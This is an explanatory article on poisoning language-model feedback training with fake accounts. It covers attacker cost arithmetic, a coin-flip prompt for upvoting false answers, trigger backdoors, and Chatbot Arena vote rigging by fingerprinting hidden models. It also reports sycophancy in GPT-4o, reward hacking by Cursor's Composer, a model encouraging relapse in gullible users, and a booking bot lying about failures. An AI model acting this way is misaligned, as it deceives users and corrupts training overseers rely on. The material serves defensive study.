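# Fake accounts and trust weighting in user feedback for language models

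## How user feedback reaches a model, and what a fake-account attack on it is

A large language model is a program that writes text one fragment at a time, each time predicting what should follow. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google run chat assistants on such models (ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini) and train new versions partly on material from ordinary users. Users click thumbs up or thumbs down under an answer, choose between two answers, keep or delete code the model wrote, or complain in their next message. Any of these signals counts as user feedback once a company uses it to train or rank a model.

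Companies that train models on user feedback tend to treat each account as one person. Someone who controls many accounts can therefore make a preference look widely shared, and training then moves the model toward it. Computer scientists call this a Sybil attack. How serious it is for language models depends on a few quantities, which are easier to understand after following a single rating from the click to the changed model.

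### From the click to the changed model

When a user gives a response a thumbs up, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation attached to the rating, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance*. An attacker can therefore choose the question as well as the rating, and the question gives them the most freedom. Users also give feedback in the messages they type. In *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024) extracted more than 170,000 reactions from what people typed to chat models and trained models on them. A fake user can give this kind of feedback by typing "thanks, that's right".

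*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes in unusual detail how Meta trained its AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger through 15 versions. Software first drops conversations that contain private or unsafe material. It then converts each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and prunes prompts with similar meanings, which would probably hamper an attacker who sends the same prompt a thousand times. Finally, the team adjusts the mix so that at least 10% of the samples are first turns of a conversation and no single character accounts for more than 3%. The main constraints listed in the paper do not include a limit on how much one user may contribute.

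Feedback that passes the filter has to be converted into a form that a training program can use. One such form is a reward, a number that scores an answer. Meta trained a classifier on past clicks to estimate the probability that a user will give a thumbs up to answer *y* in conversation *x*, and the classifier can then score answers that no human has rated. Through the classifier, a poisoned rating (one given to make the trained model behave as the attacker wants) can affect scores in conversations the attacker never touched.

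The other route is a preference pair, an answer that someone chose set against one that they rejected. Meta's reward model for such pairs assigns each answer a score *r*, and training minimizes

loss = −log σ(*r*(chosen) − *r*(rejected)), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)).

If the model already scores the chosen answer 2 points above the rejected one, the loss is about 0.13 and training changes the model little. If it scores the chosen answer 2 points below, the loss is about 2.13 and training changes the model much more, to reverse the order. The formula doesn't account for who chose the answer.

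Preference tuning then changes the chat model itself, so that it gives well-rated answers more often and badly rated ones less often. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an update makes high-scoring answers more likely. Some methods skip the separate reward model. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) learns from individual ratings, raising the probability of answers with a thumbs up and lowering that of answers with a thumbs down, relative to a reference copy of the model. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) used KTO to study poisoned feedback.

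Nie and colleagues at Meta found that people often give a thumbs up at the end of a conversation, when they are saying thank you or good night, so a model trained to predict thumbs learns to reward flattery. People also tend to leave a clarifying question unrated and reward the concrete answer that follows, so the same model favors long answers over useful questions. The team judged such models unfit for direct use in reinforcement learning and used them only as an extra score in rejection sampling, where the system generates several answers to a prompt and trains on the best one. This limits how much any rater, honest or not, can affect the model, although Meta did not choose this method with attackers in mind.

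Before releasing a model, companies run benchmarks, ask staff to try it, and hold an A/B test, in which a random group of users gets the new version while another group keeps the old one. Meta's twelfth version shows why the A/B test matters. Training had overfitted the reward. The reward model for user traffic scored the new answers higher 70.7% of the time, which is unusually high, but in the A/B test one measure of engagement barely moved and the other fell by 2.9%.

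### OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. Within two days the company could see that the model had become sycophantic. It flattered people and, by OpenAI's account, also validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt late on 27 April and began a full rollback the next day. It then published two post-mortems, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* on 29 April and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* on 2 May.

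The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked good alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings, which sometimes favor agreeable answers, had probably amplified the shift. In its earlier post-mortem, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

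The checks mostly failed. Offline evaluations looked good, but none run before launch tracked sycophancy. The small group of A/B test users seemed to like the model. Some expert testers reported that its behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway because the users' signals were positive. Those signals included thumbs and side-by-side preferences, so OpenAI was evaluating the update with much the same kind of feedback that had helped to shape it. An attacker with accounts in the test group could submit feedback there too.

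Even without an attacker, ratings appear to have helped change a model so much that OpenAI withdrew it from a service with 500 million weekly users. The thumbs signal can't be the whole explanation, since OpenAI changed several things at once and hedged its own diagnosis. Neither post-mortem gives the number of ratings, their weight, or any limit on how much one account could contribute. The episode is also a poor model of an attack in one respect, because the shift was broad, matched honest raters' tastes, and showed up everywhere within days. Someone who wanted ChatGPT to recommend a particular product or repeat one false claim would be seeking a change that few users ever saw.

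OpenAI's remedies were to treat behavior problems as grounds for blocking a launch, to add a voluntary early-testing phase for some releases, and to give more weight to testers' impressions and long-term user satisfaction. These remedies address bad judgment about honest feedback, and none deals with who is behind the accounts.

### Cursor's real-time training

Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI models, learns mostly from what programmers do. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain et al., 2025) gives a simplified version of the reward for Tab, the model that suggests the next edit as a programmer types. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, a suggestion's expected reward is 0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*), or *p* − 0.25, so training teaches the model to make a suggestion only when it has at least a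 25% chance of being accepted. Tab handled over 400 million requests a day, and Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect the data for the next training step.

In March 2026 the company described a similar loop for Composer, a model that carries out larger coding tasks, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues). Each cycle starts with billions of tokens (fragments of text) from users' sessions with the current version. Software turns users' responses into rewards, training adjusts the model's weights, and the new version goes through automated evaluations, including the company's own CursorBench. If those show no significant regression, Cursor deploys it. The cycle takes about five hours. In A/B tests on Composer 1.5, the share of the model's edits that stayed in the codebase rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%,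 and response delay fell by 10.3%. The post gives no sample sizes or error margins, so the direction of these changes is more reliable than their exact size.

Jackson and colleagues also report two cases in which the model learned to exploit a gap in the reward. Cursor at first discarded examples in which Composer made an invalid tool call. Training then favored invalid calls on tasks that Composer was likely to fail, because discarded examples were never penalized. In the other case, the model put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since unwritten code could not be penalized. Cursor noticed the falling edit rate through monitoring and changed the reward. The first case matters for defenses against fake accounts because a rule that discards data also affects what the model learns.

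To poison this loop, an attacker would have to run coding sessions and keep the bad edits, which takes more effort than clicking thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Large batches also make an attack harder, because one account's sessions make up a small part of each. But an attacker could see within hours whether anything had changed. The automated evaluations may be the weakest point. Hillel and colleagues trained a small model on data in which 10% of the examples contained an invented fact. The model then picked the falsehood in 97% of multiple-choice trials, while its score on a general benchmark fell only from 63.2% to 62.9%. The researchers wrote those training examples directly, which no ordinary user can do, but the result suggests that evaluations built to catch a general decline would miss a narrow change.

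### What the large companies now train on

OpenAI may train on conversations in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex unless the user opts out. If a user who has opted out leaves a rating in a conversation, OpenAI may still train on that conversation. By default, OpenAI does not train on data from business accounts or API customers.

Anthropic lets consumers decide whether it trains on their chats. Since September 2025 the setting has been on unless the user turns it off, and Anthropic may process reported feedback either way (Wheeler, 2025, *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*). According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, when a user clicks thumbs up or thumbs down, the company stores the whole conversation for up to five years and may use that feedback for training. According to its article of the same title for commercial customers, Anthropic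 does not train on their data by default, except for what people report through the feedback button. The owner of a team plan can switch that button off.

Google's position is much the same for consumers. In its *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers the Gemini 3 Pro family, Google confirms that it trains on users' chats with Gemini. Users who have turned off the setting that lets Google learn from their chats can still send feedback. If they do, Google collects their last 24 hours of chats along with the feedback, according to its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* and the answers published with that notice.

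At all three companies, using the rating button can allow data into training that a privacy setting would otherwise keep out. Most of this wording only reserves the right to use the data, however. Only OpenAI describes a specific use of thumbs ratings as a reward in these documents.

Anthropic separates feedback from the user's ID before using it, and Google keeps reviewed feedback for up to three years disconnected from the account. This protects privacy, but a company that wants to defend against fake accounts by limiting or weighting ratings by account has to do so before it disconnects them, or keep a pseudonymous label for each account afterward. Neither company explains in its privacy rules which of the two it does, if either.

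### The terms

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sybil attack | One party controls many accounts that a system counts as separate people | A marketing firm rates a chatbot's answers from 300 accounts, and the company sees 300 satisfied users |
| Fake account | An account that does not stand for a distinct person using the service in their own right | An employee of that firm opens an account only to upvote answers that name a client |
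| Farmed account | A fake account that its owner keeps active for weeks or months so that it looks established | The account asks homework questions from January and casts its first poisoned rating in April |
| Rate limit | A limit on how many actions an account may take in a given time | An account may submit 20 ratings a day |
| Per-user cap | A limit on how many of one account's ratings, or how much of their effect, enter training | The company trains on at most 10 ratings from any account, however many it cast |
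| Trust weight | A number that multiplies an account's ratings according to how far the system trusts the account | A rating counts 0.1 from a week-old account and 1 from a two-year-old one |

A rate limit restricts how many ratings an account can cast in a given time, while a cap restricts how many of them are used in training. Over a 90-day collection period, one account could cast 1,800 ratings under the rate limit in the table, but the cap would admit only 10 of them to training. A firm that pays 300 real customers of a chatbot to upvote its clients from their own accounts poisons the ratings, but this is not a Sybil attack because each account belongs to a different person. A check for distinct people would pass all 300 accounts.

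### The attacker's arithmetic

Three quantities set the price of an attack: the number of poisoned ratings it needs, *N* (the poisoning budget), the number that the company will use from each account, *k*, and the price of an account, *a*. Leaving aside the labor of rating, the cost is roughly

cost = *a* × *N* / *k*, with the number of accounts rounded up.

In an invented example, an attack needs 200 ratings, each account is capped at 10 ratings, and a new account costs $1. The attacker needs 20 accounts, which cost $20. If new accounts get a trust weight of 0.1, the attacker needs 200 accounts, which cost $200. If detection also removes half of the accounts before their ratings count, the attacker needs 400, which cost $400. The attacker could instead buy established, farmed accounts that carry full weight. At the same detection rate, 40 of those are enough, so this is cheaper as long as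 an established account costs less than ten times as much as a new one. The protection from trust weights therefore depends on how much more an established account costs than a new one.

Each defense changes one of these numbers. Caps, rate limits and trust weights reduce *k*, as does user-level differential privacy, which guarantees that adding or removing all of one user's data changes the probability of any training outcome by at most a set factor. Identity checks, fees and proof of personhood (a way to show that a distinct human is behind an account) raise *a*. Detection also raises *a*, because the attacker has to replace the accounts the company removes. *N* is harder to influence. A company can raise it by giving raw ratings less weight in the reward, as Meta did, or by filtering out suspicious conversations regardless of who sent them.

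With no cap, *k* may exceed *N*, and the attacker needs no fake accounts. Hillel and colleagues studied this situation with a single ordinary user who can only write prompts and rate answers. Their attacker asks the model to flip a coin and reply with either a true statement or a false one, then upvotes the false one whenever it comes up. Hundreds of these interactions were enough in their tests. Once the company limits what one account can do, the attacker needs fake accounts, but if nothing checks new accounts, the attacker can buy them at the market price.

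### The public record of real attacks

Nobody appears to have publicly confirmed a feedback attack by fake accounts on a deployed language model, judging by the research literature and the companies' own documents. Hillel and colleagues worked in the laboratory, with models of about 7 billion parameters and simulated logs of an attacker's conversations, and changed no product. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) reproduces a real logged conversation in which a user praises a model for jailbroken answers, meaning answers the user got by prompting the model to ignore its safety rules. Such feedback could push a model in a harmful direction, but it came from one user and involved no fake accounts. In its GPT-4o post-mortems, OpenAI blamed its own handling of feedback and mentioned no manipulation.

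Perhaps nobody has thought the attack worth the trouble, but one could also have gone unnoticed. The GPT-4o change came to light because it affected nearly every conversation, and a false claim about one company or one medicine would affect far fewer. The companies would be the first to know of a real attempt, but none of the documents discussed here gives the number of ratings a company has discarded as fake.

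## Training experiments: how many hostile ratings change a model

Researchers have no confirmed attack to study, so they have estimated how much poisoned feedback it takes to change a model by poisoning feedback themselves and training models on it. Their estimates range from a couple of hundred poisoned examples to several thousand. Much of the variation comes from how much of the training data the attacker could write and what the researchers counted as a changed model.

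### An attacker who can only ask and rate

In the attack that Hilel and colleagues tested, the attacker writes a prompt *x*, the model writes an answer *y*, and the attacker gives feedback *f*, which is +1 for a thumbs up and −1 for a thumbs down. Because the model writes *y*, the attacker can't put a false statement in the training data with a thumbs up unless the model produces it first.

A useful prompt therefore has to resemble the question that other people will later ask, or the change won't carry over to them. It also has to make the model produce the false answer reasonably often, but not every time.

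The last condition looks odd, but it follows from the way KTO works. Training with KTO minimizes the average, over all ratings, of

loss = 1 − σ(*f* · β · [*r*(*x*, *y*) − *z*(*x*)]), where *r*(*x*, *y*) = log(π(*y* | *x*) / π_ref(*y* | *x*)).

Here π(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the model gives answer *y* to prompt *x*, and π_ref is the same probability in a frozen reference copy. The term *z*(*x*) is the average of *r* over the answers the model now gives, so it measures how far the model has drifted from the copy on that prompt. The constant β, which Hilel and colleagues set to 0.1, balances following the ratings against staying close to the copy. Lowering the loss makes an upvoted answer more probable and a downvoted one less probable.

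Upvoting an answer whose probability is already near 1 does almost nothing, because that probability can't rise much further. An answer whose probability is near 0 hardly ever appears, so the attacker rarely gets to upvote it. In a simplified case with two possible answers, where the false one has probability *q*, each upvote moves the model in proportion to 1 − *q*. The attacker can cast one in a fraction *q* of attempts, so the average effect per attempt is proportional to *q*(1 − *q*). That is 0.25 when *q* is 0.5 and about 0.01 when *q* is either 0.01 or 0.99, so an attempt has roughly 25 times as much effect on a balanced prompt as on one of these lopsided ones.

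The coin-flip prompt is meant to strike this balance. On a workshop poster, Hilel and colleagues report that the false answer came up 68% of the time with Zephyr-7B (the model they trained), 46.67% with Qwen 2.5 and 43% with GPT-5. A large commercial model therefore also follows the prompt, but this shows only that an attacker could collect the false answers, since the team did not train GPT-5 on them.

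### What the poisoned ratings changed

The basic experiment used 2,000 training examples, of which 200 (10%) were poisoned. The multiple-choice test gives the trained model a true and a false statement, and the attack succeeds if the model assigns the false one a higher probability. The free-form test asks an open question such as "What is a Wag?" (an animal the team invented), and a stronger model, GPT-4o, judges whether the answer repeats the planted claim. The table combines results from the two versions of the paper and the poster.

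| What the attacker taught | Multiple choice, before | Multiple choice, after | Free-form, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| An invented animal exists | 5% | 51%, or 65% with the target question added to the prompt | 11% to 16% |
| False financial headlines | 34% | 80.7% | 8% |
| Code that skips a security check | 0% to 3% | 53% | 60% |

A model that picked at random between the two statements in the multiple-choice test would score 50%, so a score of 51% means that the ratings removed the model's resistance to the false claim without making the model prefer it. At 65%, the model does lean toward the false claim.

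The financial headlines are closer to what a real attacker might want. They included a 9% one-day fall in the S&P 500 and an emergency interest-rate rise by the Federal Reserve. Zephyr-7B already preferred the false headline about a third of the time, which the researchers attributed to the weakness of a small model. The poster gives 86.7% where the revised paper gives 80.7%.

The team varied the number of poisoned ratings from 0 to 1,000 and of ordinary ratings from 0 to 10,000, with 240 training runs for each combination. With 2,000 ordinary ratings, going from 0 to 1,000 poisoned ones increased the success rate from 26.75% to 85%. With 10,000 ordinary ratings, the same change raised it from 32% to 73%.

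The paper's two versions differ by a factor of ten on how many poisoned ratings produced that last figure, and so on how many an attacker would need. The revised version reports 73% for one poisoned rating to 100 ordinary ones, which would mean 100 among 10,000. The first version reports it for 1,000 among 10,000. The first version describes both ends of the range, so 1,000 seems better supported.

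The insecure code also needed more poisoned ratings than the invented animal. The training set had 5,000 examples, of which 2,000 (40%) were poisoned. The researchers' remark that a few hundred poisoned ratings are enough doesn't fit this experiment.

### Free-form answers and DPO

People mostly ask chatbots open questions, so the free-form test is a better measure of the harm an attack could do. The judge gives each answer two scores from 0 to 1, one for repeating the planted claim and one for subtler influence, such as a negative slant. It weights the scores 0.7 and 0.3 and counts the answer as poisoned if the total is at least 0.4. Subtle influence alone can contribute at most 0.3, so a poisoned answer has to repeat at least some of the claim.

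Even when 5,000 of the 10,000 examples were poisoned, the invented fact appeared in only 16% of free-form answers. An attacker on a popular service is unlikely to supply anywhere near half of all ratings. For the free-form test, Hilel and colleagues cut the learning rate to a fifth of the one used for the multiple-choice test and went through the data three times instead of once, to keep the model from collapsing. The models behind the multiple-choice figures may therefore have been more damaged than their steady scores on a general benchmark suggest.

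Insecure code was the exception, at 60%. One likely reason is that the attacker only had to change one setting in a program the model would have written anyway, but had to introduce a claim about an unknown animal from scratch. If so, it may be easier to make small changes to common answers, such as which product a list names first, than to plant new facts. Nobody seems to have tested this directly.

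The choice of training method also made a large difference. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) learns from pairs of answers without a separate reward model. It uses the pair loss described earlier, but each answer's score is β times the log ratio *r* from the KTO formula. With the same model, data and poisoning ratios, the DPO-trained model gave the false claim in 11% of multiple-choice answers and 5% of free-form answers. The untuned model scored 5% on the multiple-choice questions about the invented animal. In the abstract of the conference version, Hilel and colleagues write that the effects persist under both methods, but the DPO results support that claim only weakly.

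In a newer experiment with similar results, described in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), researchers poisoned 10% of the pairs in a DPO run to make a model speak negatively about AI whenever the subject came up. The models learned to prefer the attacker's answer on nearly all the poisoned training pairs, but on new prompts the behavior appeared only 30% of the time with a Pythia model and 7% with a Qwen model. The researchers suggest that DPO widens the gap in likelihood between two answers without directly making the poisoned one likely, since the gap can also widen when the rejected answer becomes less likely.

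DPO is not safe in general, though. In *DPOison-VL* (2026), which tested models that read images as well as text, poisoning 2% of the pairs made one model describe junk food as healthy in 97% of tests. The same 2% succeeded in 87% of tests on a larger model from the same family and in 48.5% on an unrelated model of similar size. The attacker picked the pairs with the greatest expected effect on the model's preferences from a pool of candidates. A user who can only rate the model's own responses can't select pairs this way. The gap between 87% and 48.5% also suggests that the share of poisoned pairs an attack needs varies by model.

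### What the experiments left out

Hilel and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments were small. The first version covered two invented entities, four headlines and one coding flaw on a single model. They also note that companies may already have filters that stop the attack, and they contacted the major providers about it.

The simulation has other gaps that matter more for fake accounts. It doesn't include accounts, so it has no per-user cap, which would force an attacker to spread the ratings over many accounts. Unlike Meta, it also doesn't prune similar prompts, and hundreds of requests to flip a coin and repeat one of two sentences would stand out. An attacker could reword the prompts, but the experiments don't show how much of the effect would remain.

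A subtler problem is that no honest user in the simulation contradicted the attacker, because the ordinary ratings came from UltraFeedback, a public dataset on which Zephyr-7B had already trained. The team chose it because it should leave the model's behavior mostly unchanged. On a real service, some of the people who asked about the Federal Reserve would downvote a false answer. Hardly anyone asks about an invented animal, so the simulation may be realistic for that case. An attacker who picked an obscure company or a rare disease would also meet little opposition.

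Raters also can't influence some parts of a modern training process. In Group Relative Policy Optimization, a form of reinforcement learning, a program can score the model's answers against fixed rules, and *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) points out that such a process uses no outside preference labels. Hilel and colleagues tested only preference tuning, so their results don't show how much of the effect would remain after a company had trained the model on other signals too.

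### Whether the budget grows with the data

Poisoned ratings made up 10% or more of the training data in most of these experiments, and a large service collects far more than 10,000 ratings. If a company trains on 10 million, an attacker who needs a fixed share of 10% must supply a million ratings, but one who needs a fixed number may still need about a thousand. Whether attackers need a fixed share or a fixed number affects the price of an attack more than any other unknown.

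The best evidence for a fixed number comes from an earlier stage of training. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch at four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). In the main runs, the smallest model trained on about 12 billion tokens and the largest on about 260 billion. Extra runs halved or doubled the data for the two smaller models. The team mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset. Each document contained a passage of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The aim was to create a backdoor, a behavior that appears only when the trigger does. Here, the model was meant to write gibberish after the phrase and behave normally otherwise.

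The researchers counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is, by more than 50. With 250 documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, while attacks with 100 documents failed. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training text. That model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest model, but this did not protect it.

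Souly and colleagues also tested fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples and so is closer to the stage where ratings are used. They taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed. For each poisoned example, the dataset included one harmful request without the trigger, which the model should refuse, plus a varying amount of harmless material. Raising the unpoisoned data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples needed to teach this behavior. The pattern held for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service.

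The sweep by Hilel and colleagues loosely fits this. With 1,000 poisoned ratings, increasing the number of ordinary ratings from 2,000 to 10,000 cut the attack's success rate from 85% to 73%, a much smaller drop than a fixed-share rule would predict. But the gap between a laboratory dataset and a service with hundreds of millions of users is much larger than fivefold.

A result for 250 poisoned documents may not apply to 250 ratings. Souly and colleagues let the attacker write the poisoned text, while a rater has to get the model to produce it. Their trigger phrase almost never appears in clean data, so clean examples do little to undo the backdoor. A false claim about a well-known company, by contrast, competes with everything else the model has learned about that company, and possibly with other users' ratings. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*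 (2026) also cites a proof by Nika and colleagues that an attacker who injects preference data may need a large poisoned set to mislead training on a fixed dataset.

It is also unclear how long a planted behavior lasts. When Souly and colleagues continued training a poisoned model on clean text, the backdoor slowly weakened, and they did not test whether it would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) tested whether posts planted in simulated public discussions could make models favor one name over another. After instruction tuning, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the effect, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters kept less than 15%. The effects of hostile ratings plausibly last longer, because ratings enter later in the process and less training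 follows to weaken them, but these experiments did not measure this.

### Earlier experiments, by how much the attacker controlled

The attackers in most earlier studies had more power than a chatbot user. The most powerful wrote the training examples themselves. According to Souly and colleagues, Wan and colleagues showed in 2023 that about 100 poisoned instruction examples could make a model treat an arbitrary phrase as negative. In the same year, Rando and Tramèr poisoned a reward model's training data so that a trigger phrase would elicit harmful answers. Baumgärtner and colleagues (2024) wrote both the prompts and the answers in preference data, and needed only a few examples to make a model speak more favorably of a chosen subject.

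Other researchers let the attacker change only the labels, swapping which of two existing answers counts as better. In *RLHFPoison* (2023), the goal was to make a model write longer answers, which cost the operator more to produce. Flipping carefully selected labels achieved this and left the model's safety scores intact. Flipping labels at random had little effect on length and made the model noticeably more harmful. Accounts that vote at random would therefore steer a model poorly and be easier to notice. Wu and colleagues (2024) studied label flips against reward models, and Pathmanathan and colleagues (2024) did similar work on DPO. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) analyzes DPO mathematically and explains that label flips are hard to plan because each preference is only a choice between two answers and affects the trained model indirectly.

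The attacker in *The Dark Side of Human Feedback* (Chen and colleagues, 2024) is closer to an ordinary user, working through the prompts that users submit. Hilel and colleagues then added the rating button and removed all access to the training data. In their own comparison, the attack was much less effective without that access, as a user who could only prompt and rate reached 65% in multiple choice, compared with the 97% mentioned earlier for an attacker who wrote the answers.

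### A small group the model can recognize

A few ratings can also change a model for only some people. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs up and thumbs down from users simulated by other language models. They used KTO in a loop, so each new version of the model produced the conversations for the next round.

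In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot about a harmful wish, such as a return to drug use. "Gameable" users gave positive feedback when the chatbot encouraged the wish, and the others rewarded sound advice. When only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage their harmful wishes and still behaved properly with nearly everyone else. It could tell the two groups apart because each conversation included a description of the user. The gameable users' descriptions hinted that they were gullible, but the researchers found that the exact cue made no difference. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no change from the original model.

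Nobody in this experiment meant any harm, but a group of fake accounts could produce the same pattern of ratings on purpose. Williams and colleagues raise the possibility that users could train a model, deliberately or by accident, to behave badly only toward people with a certain profile. If fake accounts differ visibly from real customers, the model may learn to give the poisoned answer only to the fake accounts. To reach real customers, the accounts have to look like them, which adds to their cost. The 2% was a share of the users in one narrow setting, where training ran until the reward stopped rising, so it doesn't show what share of a whole service's users an attacker would need.

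Something similar has happened in production. Nie and colleagues found that the balance of positive and negative ratings at Meta varied a lot between uses, such as romantic role-play and image generation. Their reward models could then score a conversation by its type instead of the quality of the answer. The models picked up this context from real feedback, but Meta's team did not report that they singled out particular users.

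Williams and colleagues tried two remedies that a company might also use against poisoned ratings. Mixing in standard safety data did little to reduce the harmful behavior, even when it made up as much as 75% of the training data, though it improved the model's benchmark scores. The other remedy was to have a second model remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in a test where the chatbot had to book travel, the model trained on the remaining conversations stopped lying about failed bookings and began steering customers away from booking at all. Screening also works only if the harm is visible in the conversation, and a made-up headline about interest rates looks like ordinary news.

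## Simulations on real voting records: what it takes to move the Chatbot Arena leaderboard

The training experiments used stand-ins for honest users because companies keep their rating logs private. Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is an exception. The website ranks language models by its visitors' votes and has released many of the voting records, so researchers can add hostile votes to real ones and recalculate the ranking. Two teams did this with about 1.7 million votes.

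Arena's votes rank models, but some of its data also reaches the companies that train them. Under its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, Arena shares conversations from tests of unreleased models with the developers to help them improve. An older policy, LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, also offered developers samples of up to 20% of the votes.

### From votes to ratings

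A visitor types a prompt and receives answers from two randomly chosen models whose names the site hides. The visitor votes for one answer or declares a tie, and the site then reveals the names. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast before the reveal count toward the ranking.

Arena turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model for paired comparisons. Each language model *i* gets a rating *Q*ᵢ, and the probability that a voter prefers *i* to *j* is

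Pr(*i* beats *j*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*Q*ᵢ − *Q*ⱼ) / *s*)),

where *s* sets the scale. On the scale that chess players use, a model 100 points ahead should win about 64% of its votes. The fitting procedure looks for the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable. Reward models learn from preference pairs in the same way, except that they score single answers and Arena scores whole models.

The fit averages over all votes, so only their proportions matter. If the number of honest votes doubles and their proportions stay the same, an attacker needs twice as many hostile votes to shift a rating by the same amount. An attacker on this leaderboard therefore needs a fixed share of the votes, but whether the same holds for training data is still an open question. New models are the easiest to move because they have fewer votes. Arena lists a model once its rating has stabilized, which takes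 at least 1,000 votes.

### Recognizing a model by its answers

To promote a model, an attacker first has to recognize it while its name is hidden. Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, found that this takes little skill. They sent the same prompts to 22 models repeatedly and counted the words in the answers. For each prompt, they took 50 answers from the target model and 50 from the others, trained a classifier (a program that sorts items into categories) on four fifths of them, and tested it on the rest.

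The length of an answer alone identified the model with 63% to 78% accuracy on English prompts, where guessing would be right half the time. Using how often each word appeared raised accuracy to 92% to 96%. With the best type of prompt, such as math, coding or a language other than English, accuracy passed 95% for most models. Asking "Who are you?" also worked, but it usually revealed only the model's family, and Arena already discards votes when an answer names the model.

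The model's own developer can identify its answers even more easily. Huang and colleagues point out that a developer can log every answer its service produces and look for a match, or add a hidden watermark to the text. Developers also have an obvious motive, since a high rank is good advertising.

### Why 3,127 votes take 206,000 battles

The team then simulated the attack on 1,670,250 recorded votes from 477,322 users. The attacker recognized the target with 95% accuracy, voted for it whenever it seemed to appear, and otherwise abstained. The researchers counted votes separately from interactions, which are all the battles (pairs of answers) the attacker requested, whether or not it voted. They recalculated the ranking after every 1,000 battles, so the battle counts are rounded.

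| Change in rank | Votes | Battles |
|---|---|---|
| 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| 5th to 4th | 322 | 18,000 |
| 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

The two counts differ so much because the attacker can't choose which models appear and has nothing to vote for when the target model is absent. If all 129 models are equally likely to appear, a given model is in 2 of every 129 battles, or about 1.55%. That share of 206,000 battles is roughly 3,200, close to the 3,127 votes in the simulation.

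A classifier with 95% accuracy can still produce more false alarms than correct detections when the target is this rare. About 203,000 of the 206,000 battles don't include the target. If the classifier wrongly flags 5% of those, the attacker casts more than 10,000 votes in the wrong battles, over three times as many as in the right ones. The published vote counts match the target's share of battles so closely that they appear to leave out these false alarms. If so, a real attacker would cast more votes than the table shows.

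The number of votes needed to move a model one place also varied widely, from 163 to 3,125 within the top five. Huang and colleagues summarize such moves as taking fewer than 1,000 votes, but two of the eight they list took more. Pushing GPT-4o down from third to fourth took the most. GPT-4o already had 77,509 votes, and the hostile votes made up a small part of its record. The last-placed model had only 2,443 votes, which helps explain why it could climb four places with 381 more.

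The effort needed to move the leaderboard also depends on how often Arena shows the target model. According to LMArena (2025), higher-rated models and those with uncertain ratings appeared more often. By April 2026, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) described each model's chance of being shown as typically uniform, with extra exposure for new or leading models. When a model appears more often, an attacker requests fewer battles to find it, but honest votes for it also accumulate faster.

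### Voting in every battle

Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) found in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* that an attacker can use the battles that Huang's attacker skipped. Because the Bradley-Terry model fits all ratings together, a vote between two other models also affects the target's rating.

If the target has won 60% of its votes against model A, its rating has to be about 70 points above A's to fit that record. A vote for A against a third model raises A's rating, which raises the target's too. The attacker can also vote against the model one place above the target whenever that model appears, which narrows the gap even if the target's own rating doesn't change.

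One version of the attack uses past voting records. For each battle, it recalculates the ratings under each possible vote, then picks the vote that most improves the target's rating relative to the model one place above. The other version estimates each vote's effect from the public ratings alone. Both require the attacker to identify every model, which is harder than recognizing one. With 25 models, the team's classifier identified the correct model about 79% of the time on prompts it had not seen in training.

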